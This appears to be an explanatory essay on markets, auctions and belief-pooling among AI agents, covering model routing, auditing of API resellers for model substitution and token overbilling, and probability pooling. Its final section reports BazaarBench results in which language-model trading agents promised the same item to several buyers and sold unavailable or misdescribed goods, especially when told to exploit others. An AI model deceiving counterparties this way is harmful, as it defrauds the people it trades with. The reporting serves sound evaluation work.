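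The auction estimates a plan's cost from the model's price and the plan's length. It estimates the plan's value from a statistical measure of how informative the text is and from scores by all four models, including the one that wrote it. The plan with the lowest cost minus value wins provisionally. Cheaper models can then study winning and losing plans from similar past tasks and submit a better plan.

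Alazraki and colleagues compared this auction with the largest model alone and with four existing routers, programs that choose a model for each task. Three choose based on the task description. The fourth, FrugalGPT, runs one model after another until it accepts an answer, so it can cost more than the largest model. Costs are effective prices per million tokens.

| Method | Search success | Search cost | Coding success | Coding cost |
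|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model alone | 63.8% | $0.36 | 58.4% | $0.36 |
| Willingness-to-Pay | 62.4% | $0.32 | 50.1% | $0.11 |
| CARROT | 61.3% | $0.28 | 57.1% | $0.31 |
| TensorOpera Router | 63.0% | $0.33 | 58.4% | $0.36 |
| FrugalGPT | 61.0% | $0.51 | 50.4% | $0.57 |
| Strategy auction without memory | 66.4% | $0.24 | 59.9% | $0.27 |
| Strategy auction | 67.3% | $0.21 | 61.1% | $0.27 |

The auction beat the largest model at a lower cost because the models failed on different tasks. According to Alazraki and colleagues, the largest model was more often overconfident. It sometimes relied on memory when it should have searched, or skipped basic checks, and these errors were often visible in its plan. Bidding and scoring added less than 1% to the cost on average.

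These results support reading a model's plan before choosing the model, but they provide little evidence about prices. The agents receive no payment and do not choose what to charge, so *MarketBench* does not count the method as a literal market. The method is closer to an orchestrator that asks for proposals.

### An auction or a plain router

An auction can beat a router if the bidders have information about the task that the router lacks. Suppose a bug fix is worth 10 cents to the software company. A strong model costs 5 cents per attempt and fixes 80% of bugs, while a cheap one costs 2 cents and fixes 50%. Using either model for every bug gives the company an average gain of 3 cents per bug.

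Now suppose each model knows in advance whether it can fix a particular bug, bids only if it can, and receives its cost. The cheap model takes half of the bugs, for a gain of 8 cents each. If the two models' successes are independent, the strong model fixes 80% of the rest, for a gain of 5 cents each. The average gain doubles:

0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 5 = 6 cents

If the models bid based only on their average success rates, the auction does no better than always using the same model. A router that could predict success just as well from the bug report would also achieve 6 cents, without bidding.

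*MarketBench* compares two ways of assigning 50 real software bugs to the same six models. In the market, each model stated its price and its chance of success. In the other condition, a single language model (the router) read the tasks and assigned them. The router's assignments led to 27 fixes and the market's to 23. However, an earlier run of the same market had produced 29, so chance alone can shift the result by more than the gap between the two methods. In the run with 23 fixes, one overconfident model won too many of the auctions. When the models saw their own track records before bidding, the market produced 28 fixes.

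This experiment gives no reason to prefer the auction. A single operator ran all six models and paid their costs, so the experiment also doesn't test Hayek's case for prices, which depends on knowledge being scattered among many owners.

### Checking which model answered

After choosing a provider, the buyer still has to check what it delivers. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists several ways a provider could substitute a cheaper model. It could run a smaller, compressed or altered version, or a different model.

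Substitution matters less if the buyer pays for results. On the platform of Rontogiannis and colleagues, the software company pays per query and scores the answers, so it need not care which model wrote a working fix. But the platform assumes each provider's quality stays constant. Suppose a provider passes 90% of tests on its first 10,000 queries, then switches to a model that passes 60%. Its average would take another 5,000 queries to fall to the 80% threshold. A buyer worried about such a switch should give recent answers more weight.

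Buyers without an automatic test have to work out which model they are using from its answers. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, examined ten gateways, services that resell many companies' models through one account. They trained classifiers on answers from the official services, then asked the gateways the same 55 questions five times each. The classifier recognised GPT-5 in 97% of answers from the official service. Nine of the gateways offered GPT-5. The classifier recognised it in at least 89% of answers from five of them, and in 71%, 48%, 35% and 13% of answers from the other four.

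Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied unofficial resellers of access to AI models, which often serve countries where the official services are unavailable. They found 17 such resellers in the code of 187 research papers. They then tested eight models at each of three resellers, and 11 of the 24 combinations failed an identity check. On a medical exam, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through the official service and about 37% through each of the three resellers. Zhang and colleagues stress that these checks are probabilistic, so a match with another model suggests substitution but does not prove it. A reseller that passes could also switch models later.

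Open models allow a stronger check because the buyer can run a trusted copy. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) compares the provider's answers with the copy's. If the models are the same, the provider's answer should be equally likely to rank anywhere among the copy's answers on some chosen score. A dishonest provider could send obvious test questions to the real model, so the questions need to look ordinary. Harmless differences can also cause false alarms. In experiments reported in *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), adding the instruction "You are a helpful assistant" raised this test's average false-alarm rate from 5% to 37%.

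A provider that diverts only some queries to another model is harder to catch, and *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) proposes a way to calculate how many queries an audit needs. If a provider diverts 5% of queries, an audit of 20 queries has a 36% chance of including no diverted ones, in which case even a perfect detector would find nothing. With 100 queries, the chance is below 1%.

### Checking the bill

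The buyer also has to trust the number of tokens on the bill. Lin and colleagues found that eight of the ten gateways charged exactly their published rates for GPT-4o, while the other two overcharged by 7.6% and 62.8%. For this check, they assumed the gateways' own token counts were correct.

Those counts can be wrong even when the buyer sees the whole answer, because the same text can be split into tokens in different ways. In an example from *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025), a model writes "Tangier, Morocco" as four tokens and the provider charges for seven. The paper proposes a statistical test to detect such overcharging as answers arrive. However, Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Token Inflation* that the evidence in most audits comes from the provider. They studied three auditing methods and found that a provider could inflate its bills under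 all of them.

A provider can also count tokens honestly but make its answers longer. Chen and colleagues showed that hidden changes could make answers more than ten times as long while accuracy fell by only about two percentage points on average. In their test for this padding, a buyer asks each of 20 questions twice, once normally and once with a request for more detail. The request should lengthen a normal answer considerably, but it has much less effect on one the provider has already padded.

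The test flagged seven of 15 services that resell OpenAI's models, but Chen and colleagues warn that this does not prove deliberate padding. All seven were selling GPT-5.4 or a later model, while none of the four selling the older GPT-4o mini was flagged. Chen and colleagues had set the test's thresholds using much smaller open models, so the flags may only reflect how newer models respond to a request for detail. Running the test on OpenAI's own service would help to check this.

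Better evidence needs the provider's cooperation. In *Where Did My Tokens Go?*, Du, Feng and Zhu (2026) propose signed receipts that tie each charge to a specific input, a registered model and a published price. The provider can support a receipt with secure hardware, or commit to its records in advance and produce a mathematical proof only if someone audits the bill. In tests with five models, the version with signed receipts kept at least 94% of normal throughput and added about 60 milliseconds of processing per request. Such a receipt could show that the right model produced the number of tokens billed, but not whether the buyer needed that many.

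### Rewards on a running decentralised market

Bittensor is a blockchain network that runs many markets for AI work, including inference. Suppliers, called miners, produce outputs that validators score, and the network pays both groups in its own currency. Validators who lock up (or "stake") more of this currency have more influence over the scores.

*Bittensor Protocol* (2025) measured how closely rewards in these markets followed stake and performance. Validators' rewards correlated more strongly with stake (about 0.80 to 0.95) than with performance (about 0.5). Miners' rewards correlated only weakly with performance (0.10 to 0.30), so differences in performance accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in their rewards.

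The performance measure for miners was a trust score from within the network, so these figures do not measure how good the outputs were for buyers. A validator can also copy other validators' scores instead of testing the outputs. The paper recommends tying pay more closely to performance for both miners and validators. The software company can avoid this problem because its automated tests score every fix, but Bittensor has to pay people to score outputs and then check whether they did.

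## Can agents that hold conflicting beliefs share what they know?

Unlike a buyer of bug fixes, someone who buys forecasts can't quickly test them when making a decision, and the suppliers may disagree. Each supplier's beliefs can be internally consistent and still contradict those of other suppliers.

Suppose a company keeps its stock in a riverside warehouse and a storm is coming. The warehouse will flood only if the river rises over the embankment and the pumps also fail. The company gets advice from three AI agents, which belong to a river authority, a pump maker and an insurer. (Figures about this company are invented.)

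### Consistent agents, inconsistent majorities

| Agent | Will the river rise over the embankment? | Will the pumps fail? | Will the warehouse flood? |
|---|---|---|---|
| River authority | Yes | No | No |
| Pump maker | No | Yes | No |
| Insurer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's answers contradict one another even though each agent's answers are consistent. Most agents expect the first cause of a flood and most expect the second, but most deny that there will be a flood. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) describes the same problem in courts. In separate majority votes, three judges can find that a contract was valid and that the defendant broke it, but that the defendant is not liable. The company will move its stock if it takes votes on the two causes and deduces the rest, but not if it takes a vote only on the flood.

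More premises can widen the gap. In another of List and Pettit's examples, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They ask whether the danger is serious, whether the device works and whether they can bear the loss. Each question gets two yes votes out of three, but each employee answers no to one of them, so all three oppose the purchase.

A better voting rule would not solve this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* describes four conditions for a rule: it should accept any consistent set of opinions, give a complete and consistent answer, decide each question only from the opinions on that question, and adopt any opinion that everyone shares. For connected questions like these, the only rule that meets all four is to copy the same individual every time. Deducing the answer about the flood from the votes on its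 causes breaks the third condition. A group can also leave some questions open, or settle questions in a fixed order and let earlier answers limit later ones, though whoever sets the order then has some influence over the result.

Computer scientists have the same difficulty when they merge databases. One method combines all the statements and keeps the largest sets that contain no contradiction. In an example from the encyclopedia, three of four medical experts think vaccine A works in people over 65 and one thinks it does not. The method gives no way to choose between these views because it discards who said what. Counting the experts would settle the question only if they had not all read the same study.

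Probabilities remove the contradiction in the warehouse example. If the company counts each yes as 1 and each no as 0, the averages are 2/3 for the river, 2/3 for the pumps and 1/3 for a flood, and these are consistent. But the company then has to choose among several rules for combining probabilities.

### Different definitions and late messages

Agents sometimes appear to disagree only because they define a term differently. Suppose the river authority's agent puts the chance of a flood at 0.9 and the insurer's agent puts it at 0.6. The authority may count any water over the embankment, while the insurer counts only water in the building. Both figures can then be right if the pumps fail in two out of three cases where water comes over the embankment (0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6). Averaging them would give 0.75, which is wrong under both definitions. The Gaia Network proposal includes models that translate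 between definitions, but someone first has to notice that the definitions differ.

Messages also arrive at different times. If one agent has the river reading from noon and another still has the one from 6 a.m., they may disagree now and agree an hour later. The order of arrival can also determine what happens. *Organizational Semantics* (Hewitt, 1987) gives the example of a shared bank account that holds 100. One user tries to withdraw 70 while another tries to withdraw 80. The bank pays whichever request arrives first and refuses the other. Nobody could deduce the outcome from the bank's rules and the two requests, because they don't include the order of arrival.

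### Hewitt's case against global consistency

Carl Hewitt, a computer scientist at MIT, thought that large systems should not try to remove all conflicts between their agents' beliefs. In *Open Systems*, Hewitt and de Jong (1982) expected future applications to connect subsystems that different people had built separately because of competition, distance or different goals. These subsystems would keep changing and would have nothing in common except the ability to communicate.

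In *Organizational Semantics*, Hewitt calls a small, consistent model of one part of the world, such as a company's sales forecast, a "microtheory". In his main example, the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, a microtheory of the plant's backup systems implies that it is safe, while a microtheory of an earthquake implies that it is not. Logic works well inside each microtheory, but it cannot decide between them, and merging them would cause the trouble with contradictions that Miller and Drexler described. Hewitt expected computer systems to need hundreds of thousands of overlapping microtheories and to settle particular cases by debate and negotiation. In *Offices are Open Systems* (Hewitt, 1987), he proposed due process as a central activity for organisations that handle information.

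Debate does not give the company a single probability, but the company may not need one. Suppose moving the stock costs $10,000 and a flood would destroy $50,000 worth of it. Moving it is worthwhile if the chance of a flood is above 0.2. Agents who put the chance at 0.9 and 0.6 both recommend moving, so the company does not need to resolve their disagreement. If moving costs $40,000, the threshold rises to 0.8. The agents now recommend different actions, so the company has to combine their beliefs.

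### Three ways to combine 0.9 and 0.6

Assume now that both agents mean water in the building. The calculations are easier with odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A probability of 0.9 is odds of 9 to 1, and 0.6 is odds of 1.5 to 1.

| Rule | Calculation | Chance of a flood |
|---|---|---|
| Average (linear pool) | (0.9 + 0.6) / 2 | 0.75 |
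| Logarithmic pool, equal weights | odds of √(9 × 1.5) = 3.7 | 0.79 |
| Multiplicative pool, even prior | odds of 9 × 1.5 = 13.5 | 0.93 |

With a threshold of 0.8, the company moves its stock only if it uses the multiplicative pool, which gives a higher probability than either agent's own estimate. The higher probability makes sense if both agents started at 0.5 and each then found separate evidence of a flood, because the two pieces of evidence together are stronger than either alone.

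In *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, Dietrich and List (2014) argue that the right pooling rule depends on what the agents know. The logarithmic pool suits agents who interpret the same information differently, while the multiplicative pool suits agents who each have private information. Dietrich and List defend the average only as a fair way to give everyone a say, because it does not handle evidence properly.

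The multiplicative pool also needs the probability that the agents started from. If they had a common prior, the company should divide it out once:

combined odds = (odds of A × odds of B) / prior odds

The division changes nothing when the prior is even. But suppose both agents began at 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1, because this river usually floods in such storms. The combined odds are then 13.5 / 4 = 3.4, for a probability of 0.77. The insurer's 0.6 now counts as evidence against a flood, because the insurer's evidence lowered its estimate from 0.8. The company can't tell from the 0.6 alone whether that evidence is for or against a flood.

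Pettigrew and Weisberg (2025), in *Jeffrey Pooling*, give another reason to multiply. In their example, a reader is 40% confident that one candidate will win an election and 50% confident that a second candidate will win another, and thinks the two results are linked. One newspaper column gives the first candidate 80%, and another gives the second candidate 60%. The reader combines each opinion with their own and adjusts their related beliefs to match. If they average, the second candidate ends up at 59% when they start with the column on the first candidate, and at 63% in the other order. If they multiply, the second candidate ends up at 72% in either order. Pettigrew and Weisberg prove that multiplication is the only rule that always makes the order irrelevant, given some conditions, including that the reader and the columnists are equally competent and well informed.

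Dietrich and List's advice separates shared from private information a little too neatly. *Support for geometric pooling* considers agents who start from a common prior and then receive private information. It shows that the logarithmic pool can, under certain assumptions, match what a perfect Bayesian observer would conclude from their opinions, while the average can do so only in trivial cases.

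In principle, the company could be that observer. It would treat each agent's statement as evidence, estimating, for example, how likely the insurer would be to say 0.6 if a flood were coming and how likely if one were not. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) describes this approach as natural but hard to apply, and too demanding to compute in its general form. The company would need a long record of both agents' forecasts, including how often they made the same mistakes.

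A company without such a record can still guarantee an improvement over trusting an expert chosen at random. As *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) explains, Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden matched each honest scoring rule with the pool that makes this guaranteed improvement largest. For log scoring, that is the logarithmic pool. In the warehouse example, its forecast of 0.79 scores 0.067 nats better than a randomly chosen agent does on average, whether or not the building floods. A forecast of 0.75 gains more if there is no flood, but only 0.02 nats if there is one.

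### What each rule keeps and loses

Suppose a new river reading arrives that is nine times as likely if the warehouse will stay dry as if it won't. The company could pool the agents' answers after each agent has updated on the reading, or it could pool them first and then update the result.

| Rule | Both agents update, then the company pools | The company pools, then updates |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.32 | 0.25 |
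| Logarithmic pool | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Multiplicative pool | 0.14 | 0.60 |

Only the logarithmic pool gives the same answer in either order, a property statisticians call external Bayesianity. With the average, someone who controlled the timing of the reading could influence the result. The multiplicative pool counts the reading once for each agent, which would be right if the agents had taken separate readings, but here they both received the same one. If only one agent had received the reading, the multiplicative pool would give 0.60 in either order, while the results of the other two rules would depend on the order.

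A different weakness of the logarithmic pool is that its probability for an event can depend on how finely the outcomes are divided. Suppose the river authority's 0.9 consists of 0.8 for a minor flood and 0.1 for a major one, while the insurer's 0.6 consists of 0.1 for a minor flood and 0.5 for a major one. If the company pools all three outcomes (minor, major and none) and then adds the probabilities of the two kinds of flood, it gets 0.72. If it pools only two outcomes, flood and no flood, it gets 0.79. The average gives 0.75 however finely the company divides the outcomes.

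Averaging can also fail to preserve independence. Suppose one agent gives a high river and a pump failure a probability of 0.9 each, and another gives them 0.1 each. Both agents think the two events are independent, so they put the chance of both at 0.81 and 0.01 respectively. The averages are 0.5 for each event and 0.41 for both. Independent events would give 0.25, so the averages imply a link that neither agent believes in. The logarithmic pool gives 0.25. Proofs of most entries in this table appear in Dietrich and List and in *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (2022).

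| Property | Average | Logarithmic | Multiplicative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps a probability that all agents share | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gives the same answer when someone splits an outcome | Yes | No | No |
| Handles news that every agent receives | No | Yes | No |
| Handles news that one agent receives | No | No | Yes |
| Keeps unrelated variables unrelated | No | Yes | Yes |

*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reports that no formula can have both the second and third properties unless it obeys one agent every time, similar to a known limit on voting rules. The paper also cites statisticians who think this matters little, because a pooled probability is not any one person's belief and need not behave like one. The failures are still a practical problem for the company if its suppliers can choose when to release news or how to divide up a question.

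### Evidence that arrives twice

Multiplying the agents' odds counts any evidence they share more than once. Suppose a gauge operator has a reading that raises the odds of a flood from even to 4 to 1, and sells its estimate to two advisers. The first adviser has separate evidence that doubles the odds, and reports 8 to 1. The second has evidence that multiplies them by 1.5, and reports 6 to 1. The company multiplies the two reports and gets 48 to 1, a probability of 0.98. But both reports include the gauge reading. Counting it once gives 4 × 2 × 1.5 = 12 to 1, or 0.92.

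*Removal of Data Incest in Multi-agent Social Learning in Social Networks* (2013) calls this "data incest" and notes that it makes agents overconfident. An agent's own opinion can also return to it, as *Interactive Sensing and Decision Making in Social Networks* (2014) shows for two agents that take turns sharing estimates. If the gauge operator later read a news report that quoted its own estimate, and mistook the report for independent confirmation, its odds would rise from 4:1 to 16:1 without any new information.

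Records of origin can fix this. If both advisers disclose that they used the gauge operator's estimate, the company divides 48 by 4 and gets the correct 12. *Online Reputation and Polling Systems* (2015) extends this to larger networks, where an agent may have to remove an estimate that reached it by several routes. It also gives a case in which exact removal is impossible. The company would have this problem if the advisers named their source but did not disclose its estimate, because it would know that it had counted the estimate twice but not how much to remove.

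Jordan makes a broader case for such records, which computer scientists call provenance. Users should be less certain when data comes from an earlier time, a distant place or a different source, and the records show when it does. For example, they would show that one agent was still using the 6 a.m. reading, but not that two gauges from the same manufacturer have the same fault or that someone invented a reading. In a market, sellers also have a reason to keep poor records, because if an adviser names its source, the company may buy from the source directly.

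### Prices as pooled beliefs

In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. If a contract on a flood costs 75 cents, the market in effect puts the chance of a flood at 0.75. The economist Robin Hanson designed a version that works even with very few traders. A sponsor posts an opening probability, and anyone may change it. Once the outcome is known, each trader receives

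payment = b × ln(new probability / old probability)

Both probabilities are those given to the outcome that occurred, and b sets the size of the stakes. Suppose b is $100, the sponsor opens at 0.5, and the river authority's agent moves the price to 0.9. The agent earns $59 if the warehouse floods and pays $161 if it doesn't. An agent expects to do best by moving the price to its true belief, because the rule is log scoring measured from the previous price. The payments to successive traders add up to b × ln(final probability / opening probability), so the sponsor can lose at most $69, however many agents trade.

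The rule rewards honesty but does not combine the traders' beliefs, so the final price reflects their pooled evidence only if the last trader pools it. The insurer's agent trades next. If it works out what evidence lies behind the price of 0.9 and adds its own, it moves the price to 0.93. If it trusts only its own estimate of 0.6, it expects to make $31 by moving the price back to 0.6, and the price no longer reflects the authority's evidence.

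In an ordinary market, traders have limited money or dislike risk, so they stop trading before the price reaches their own belief. *Machine Learning Markets* (Storkey, 2011) derives where the price settles when the traders are machine learning models. That price depends on the traders' utility functions, meaning how much they value each extra dollar.

| What the traders value | What the price becomes | Price with beliefs of 0.9 and 0.6 |
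|---|---|---|
| Every dollar equally, with no debt allowed (linear utility) | Median, weighted by wealth | Not unique |
| Equal percentage gains equally (logarithmic utility) | Average, weighted by wealth | 0.75 |
| Extra dollars less and less, with debt allowed (exponential utility) | Logarithmic pool, regardless of wealth | 0.79 |

The median is exact only around a price of 0.5, because at other prices a dollar buys more contracts on one side than on the other. The other two rows are the average and the logarithmic pool described earlier. Storkey also describes niche agents, which state only how they would adjust the market's current price. With exponential utility and an even starting point, their adjustments multiply, and the price reaches 0.93.

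Markets of traders with logarithmic utility also give more weight to agents whose predictions prove accurate. Suppose both agents have $100. At a price of 0.75, the river authority's agent takes a bet that leaves it with $120 if there is a flood and $40 if there isn't. The insurer's agent takes the other side and ends with $80 or $160. After a flood, the authority's agent has 60% of the money, so if the agents hold the same beliefs before the next storm, the price will be 0.78. Bayes' rule would also give the authority's agent a weight of 60%, because it gave the flood a probability of 0.9 and the insurer's agent gave it 0.6, and 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6. *Isoelastic Agents and Wealth Updates in Machine Learning Markets* (2012) shows that markets can perform this kind of Bayesian averaging. In several tests, markets using a broader family of utility functions combined models more accurately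 than the standard averages did.

The right pool for the company depends on how much the agents' evidence overlaps. In Storkey's markets, however, the traders' attitudes to risk determine which pool it gets, and nothing ensures that this is the right one. *Multi-period Trading Prediction Markets with Connections to Machine Learning* (2014) finds that a market maker that sets its own prices biases the price towards its initial belief, which can distort the result further. If that belief were 0.5 and the market maker carried as much weight as each agent, the price would settle at 0.70 instead of 0.79.

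### Beliefs that are not yet consistent

Markets can also correct contradictions like the one among the three agents. Suppose contracts that pay $1 if the river is high and $1 if a pump fails cost 67 cents each, while a contract that pays $1 if both happen costs 20 cents. A trader can sell one of each of the first two and buy one of the third, which brings in $1.14. The trader owes $1 overall if one or both events happen and nothing otherwise, so the profit is at least 14 cents. Traders will keep making this trade until the prices are consistent.

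This becomes impractical with many connected questions. Storkey notes that a full market needs a contract for every combination of answers, so 30 yes-or-no questions would need more than a billion contracts. A market with fewer contracts has to rely on traders to pass information from one contract to another.

Spotting a contradiction may also take more computation than anyone has done so far. A long program's code already determines whether it will crash, but an agent that hasn't finished checking may reasonably put the chance at 0.3. Ordinary probability theory does not allow this, because it requires agents to know everything that follows from what they know. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute addressed the problem in 2016 with logical induction. Their algorithm sets prices for mathematical statements, while a separate process slowly proves theorems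 and settles bets. The algorithm must set prices so that no trading strategy that runs in a reasonable time can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

The prices may contradict one another on any given day. But a strategy that kept exploiting the same kind of contradiction would profit without limit, so that kind must eventually disappear. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the prices become consistent in the long run and often recognise patterns well before the proofs arrive. For example, if a long list of digits looks random to every fast program, the price of a statement that a particular digit is 7 should approach one tenth. The result shows that a reasoner can have sensible beliefs before they are fully consistent. It gives little practical help with a storm, because the algorithm is far too slow to run and there is no useful limit on how long a particular contradiction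 can last.

### Market making between copies of a language model

Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, tested a simpler idea with language models. One copy of a model, the market maker, reads a claim, explains its reasoning and states the probability that the claim is true. A second copy, the trader, writes the argument it expects to move that probability the most. The market maker then gives a new probability, taking into account all the arguments so far. The two copies repeat these steps until the market maker has made ten judgments, or stop sooner if its last three probabilities are within 0.2 of one another.

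Gho and colleagues ran this with 16 models on five sets of questions about facts, common sense and ethics, and compared the market maker's first and final answers. The table shows the average change for each model family, in percentage points.

| Questions | GPT | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | +2.7 | +6.1 | +5.0 |
| Everyday dilemmas (Scruples) | +1.2 | +6.1 | +1.1 |
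| General knowledge (CommonsenseQA 2.0) | +1.0 | +6.7 | +0.9 |
| Basic moral intuitions (ETHICS) | +1.8 | +6.1 | +0.7 |
| Fairness (ETHICS) | −1.0 | +10.0 | −0.9 |

Accuracy rose in 58 of the 80 combinations of model and question set and fell in 22. Medium-sized models tended to gain most. One with 8 billion parameters improved by 11 to 18 points on every set, while the two GPT-OSS models got worse on most of them. Gho and colleagues suggest that the largest models had less room to improve and were more confident in their first answers. They report accuracy up to 8% higher than with debate, in which two models argue opposite sides. However, debate sometimes produced larger gains over its own starting point.

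The experiment uses market terms, but the paper describes no stakes or payouts, so the trader has nothing to lose by making a bad argument. Both roles used the same model, so neither had private knowledge to share. The gains might come simply from giving the model a second chance, and a fair test would compare the method with asking the model to check its own answer equally often. The stopping rule is also loose, because it counts probabilities of 0.45, 0.55 and 0.60 as agreement even though the answer has changed from false to true. Gho and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only yes-or-no questions and assumed good faith. A trader told only to change the market maker's mind could do so with a misleading argument.

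### Correcting a model with local measurements

When a model conflicts with direct measurements, averaging the two is the wrong approach. Suppose the storm has passed and the insurer wants to know what share of 10,000 homes has water damage. A model uses satellite images to estimate each home's probability of damage, and these estimates average 0.70. Inspectors visit 100 homes chosen at random and find that the share with damage is 0.10 lower than the model predicted for those homes.

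Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced a method for such cases in 2023, prediction-powered inference. It is a form of statistical inference, and it estimates an average as

estimate = average prediction for all homes + average of (measurement − prediction) for inspected homes

The insurer's estimate is 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.60. The insurer draws on the model's broad coverage and uses the inspections to correct the model's bias. Averaging 0.70 and 0.60 would give 0.65 and leave half of the bias in place.

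The method also shows how uncertain the result is. If the model's errors on individual homes have a standard deviation of 0.3, the 95% margin of error is about 0.06, so the true share is probably between 0.54 and 0.66. With the 100 inspections alone, the margin would be about 0.10. The insurer would need roughly 270 inspections for the same margin without the model, so it can work out how much the model's predictions are worth. A model whose errors varied more than the damage itself would make the estimate less precise than inspections alone.

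The inspected homes must be representative of the rest. If inspectors visited only streets near the river, the correction might not apply to homes on the hill. The method also treats the inspectors' findings as true, which assumes from the start whose belief is right. It would not help if two groups of inspectors defined damage differently.

### When no outcome settles the question

All these methods of learning whom to trust need results, and a single result is weak evidence. If the warehouse floods, a forecaster who gave a 0.93 chance of flooding looks only slightly better than one who gave 0.75. The company would typically need results from about 20 to 30 separate storms to favour one of two such forecasters by 20 to 1.

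Some questions can't be settled because nobody can observe the answer. After a flood, for example, the company can't rerun the storm to see whether newer pumps would have kept the water out. A market can take bets in advance on what will happen if the company buys new pumps, and refund them if it doesn't. But the company may buy pumps only when it expects an unusually bad storm, and the price would then reflect the storm as well as the effect of the pumps. To separate the two, the company would have to decide at random whether to buy, at least some of the time.

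If answers can be found but are expensive to find, the market could check a random sample of questions. Suppose engineers investigate one question in 20, and the market pays 20 times the normal amount on those and nothing on the rest. Traders who care only about their average earnings then have the same incentives as if the engineers investigated every question. Traders with little money would find the swings in their earnings harder to bear.

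For other questions, a person or a panel has to decide. Traders then profit by predicting the verdict, even if it is wrong. Recursive inspection could give the panel better evidence, but the panel would still decide. Hewitt's nuclear plant is a difficult case because a year without an accident is almost equally likely whether the annual risk is one in a thousand or one in a million. Engineers who disagree about that risk could trade for decades without either side losing money. They would do better to compare their assumptions about earthquakes and backup systems, some of which they can test separately.

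## Do AI agents trade competently and honestly?

Even a well-designed market works badly if its traders accept poor offers, cheat one another or keep prices high. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues expect people to want AI agents that are capable, know their principals' preferences and act on them faithfully. But an agent can be faithful to its principal and dishonest towards everyone else, for example if it sells an item it doesn't have because its principal asked it to. An agent can also be honest but unskilled, and overpay because it never looked at a second offer.

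### Selling what isn't there

In *BazaarBench*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested honesty in a simulated online market for second-hand goods. They ran three markets of 100 agents for 30 simulated days, using a different model for each market. They then copied each market several times, put one of five models in charge of 20 of the agents in each copy, and ran the copies for seven more days. The ordinary instructions told agents to list only items they owned and to describe them truthfully. A second version added targets and deadlines for completing deals. A third told agents to take money from other traders, for example by selling items they did not have. They ran all 45 combinations of market, model and instructions.

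Under the ordinary instructions, all five models sometimes tried to promise the same item to several buyers. In one case, GPT-5.5 promised its only tablet to two people. With deadlines, these attempts rose by half, from 71 to 107, while deals rose by about a third. Some of these cases may be poor bookkeeping rather than deceit, because the platform did not reserve an item when a seller accepted an offer. Reserving items at that point would remove much of the problem.

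Instructions to exploit others affected models very differently. The table shows the share of sellers' agreed deals that went through even though the item was unavailable or in worse condition than the seller claimed.

| Model | Ordinary instructions | Told to exploit others |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.1% | 16.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.9% | 55.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 15.2% | 16.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 17.5% | 31.1% |
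| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19.7% | 41.4% |
| All five | 15.4% | 33.4% |

GPT-5.4 looked about as honest as GPT-5.5 until its instructions changed. GPT-5.4 mini hardly changed, but it was not especially honest to begin with. Under both sets of instructions, it tried to list 22 items it did not own.

When agents were instructed to exploit others, average earnings rose from $20 to $33 per agent per week. Wang and colleagues then recalculated earnings, assuming that any buyer who found an item faulty or missing on inspection would refuse to complete the deal. Earnings were then $17.65 under ordinary instructions and $18.18 under dishonest ones, so inspection would remove nearly all of the gain from cheating. A dataset is harder to inspect before paying than a physical good such as a vacuum cleaner, so the result may not carry over to markets for information.

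### Holding out for the last cent

A month earlier, *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) had tested trading skill by repeating a 1962 experiment by the economist Vernon Smith. In the experiment's double auction, buyers post bids, sellers post asking prices, and a trade takes place when one side meets the other's price. Each of 11 buyers has a private maximum price and each of 11 sellers a private minimum, all between $0.75 and $3.25. If everyone trades well, six units sell for about $2.00 each and the traders gain $7.50 in total.

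Struski and colleagues ran the five-round experiment ten times with each of three models. The table compares the models' results in the last round with those of Smith's human traders. Price spread is how far prices typically were from $2.00, as a percentage of $2.00.

| Traders | Trades | Average price | Price spread | Share of possible gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5 | $1.82 | 15.6% | 67% |
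| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.1 | $2.24 | 28.1% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.2 | $2.13 | 11.7% | 91% |
| People | 6 | $2.03 | 3.5% | – |

The GPT-5.4 agents usually improved on the best offer by one cent, and waited to trade until the gap between bids and asking prices had almost closed. Rounds stopped after 300 turns, so many agents ended up with no deal. In their worst round, the GPT-5.4 agents achieved only 36% of the possible gains. More turns might have helped, but a market is less useful while its price is still settling. The smallest model did best, though the experiment was not designed to compare models by size.

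### Trading for real people

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded belongings on behalf of 69 of the company's employees, who each had $100 to spend. Claude interviewed each employee about what they wanted to buy and sell, and the agents then negotiated for a week without human help. They agreed on 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, including one in which an agent bought an employee a snowboard identical to the one he already had. The employees then exchanged the goods.

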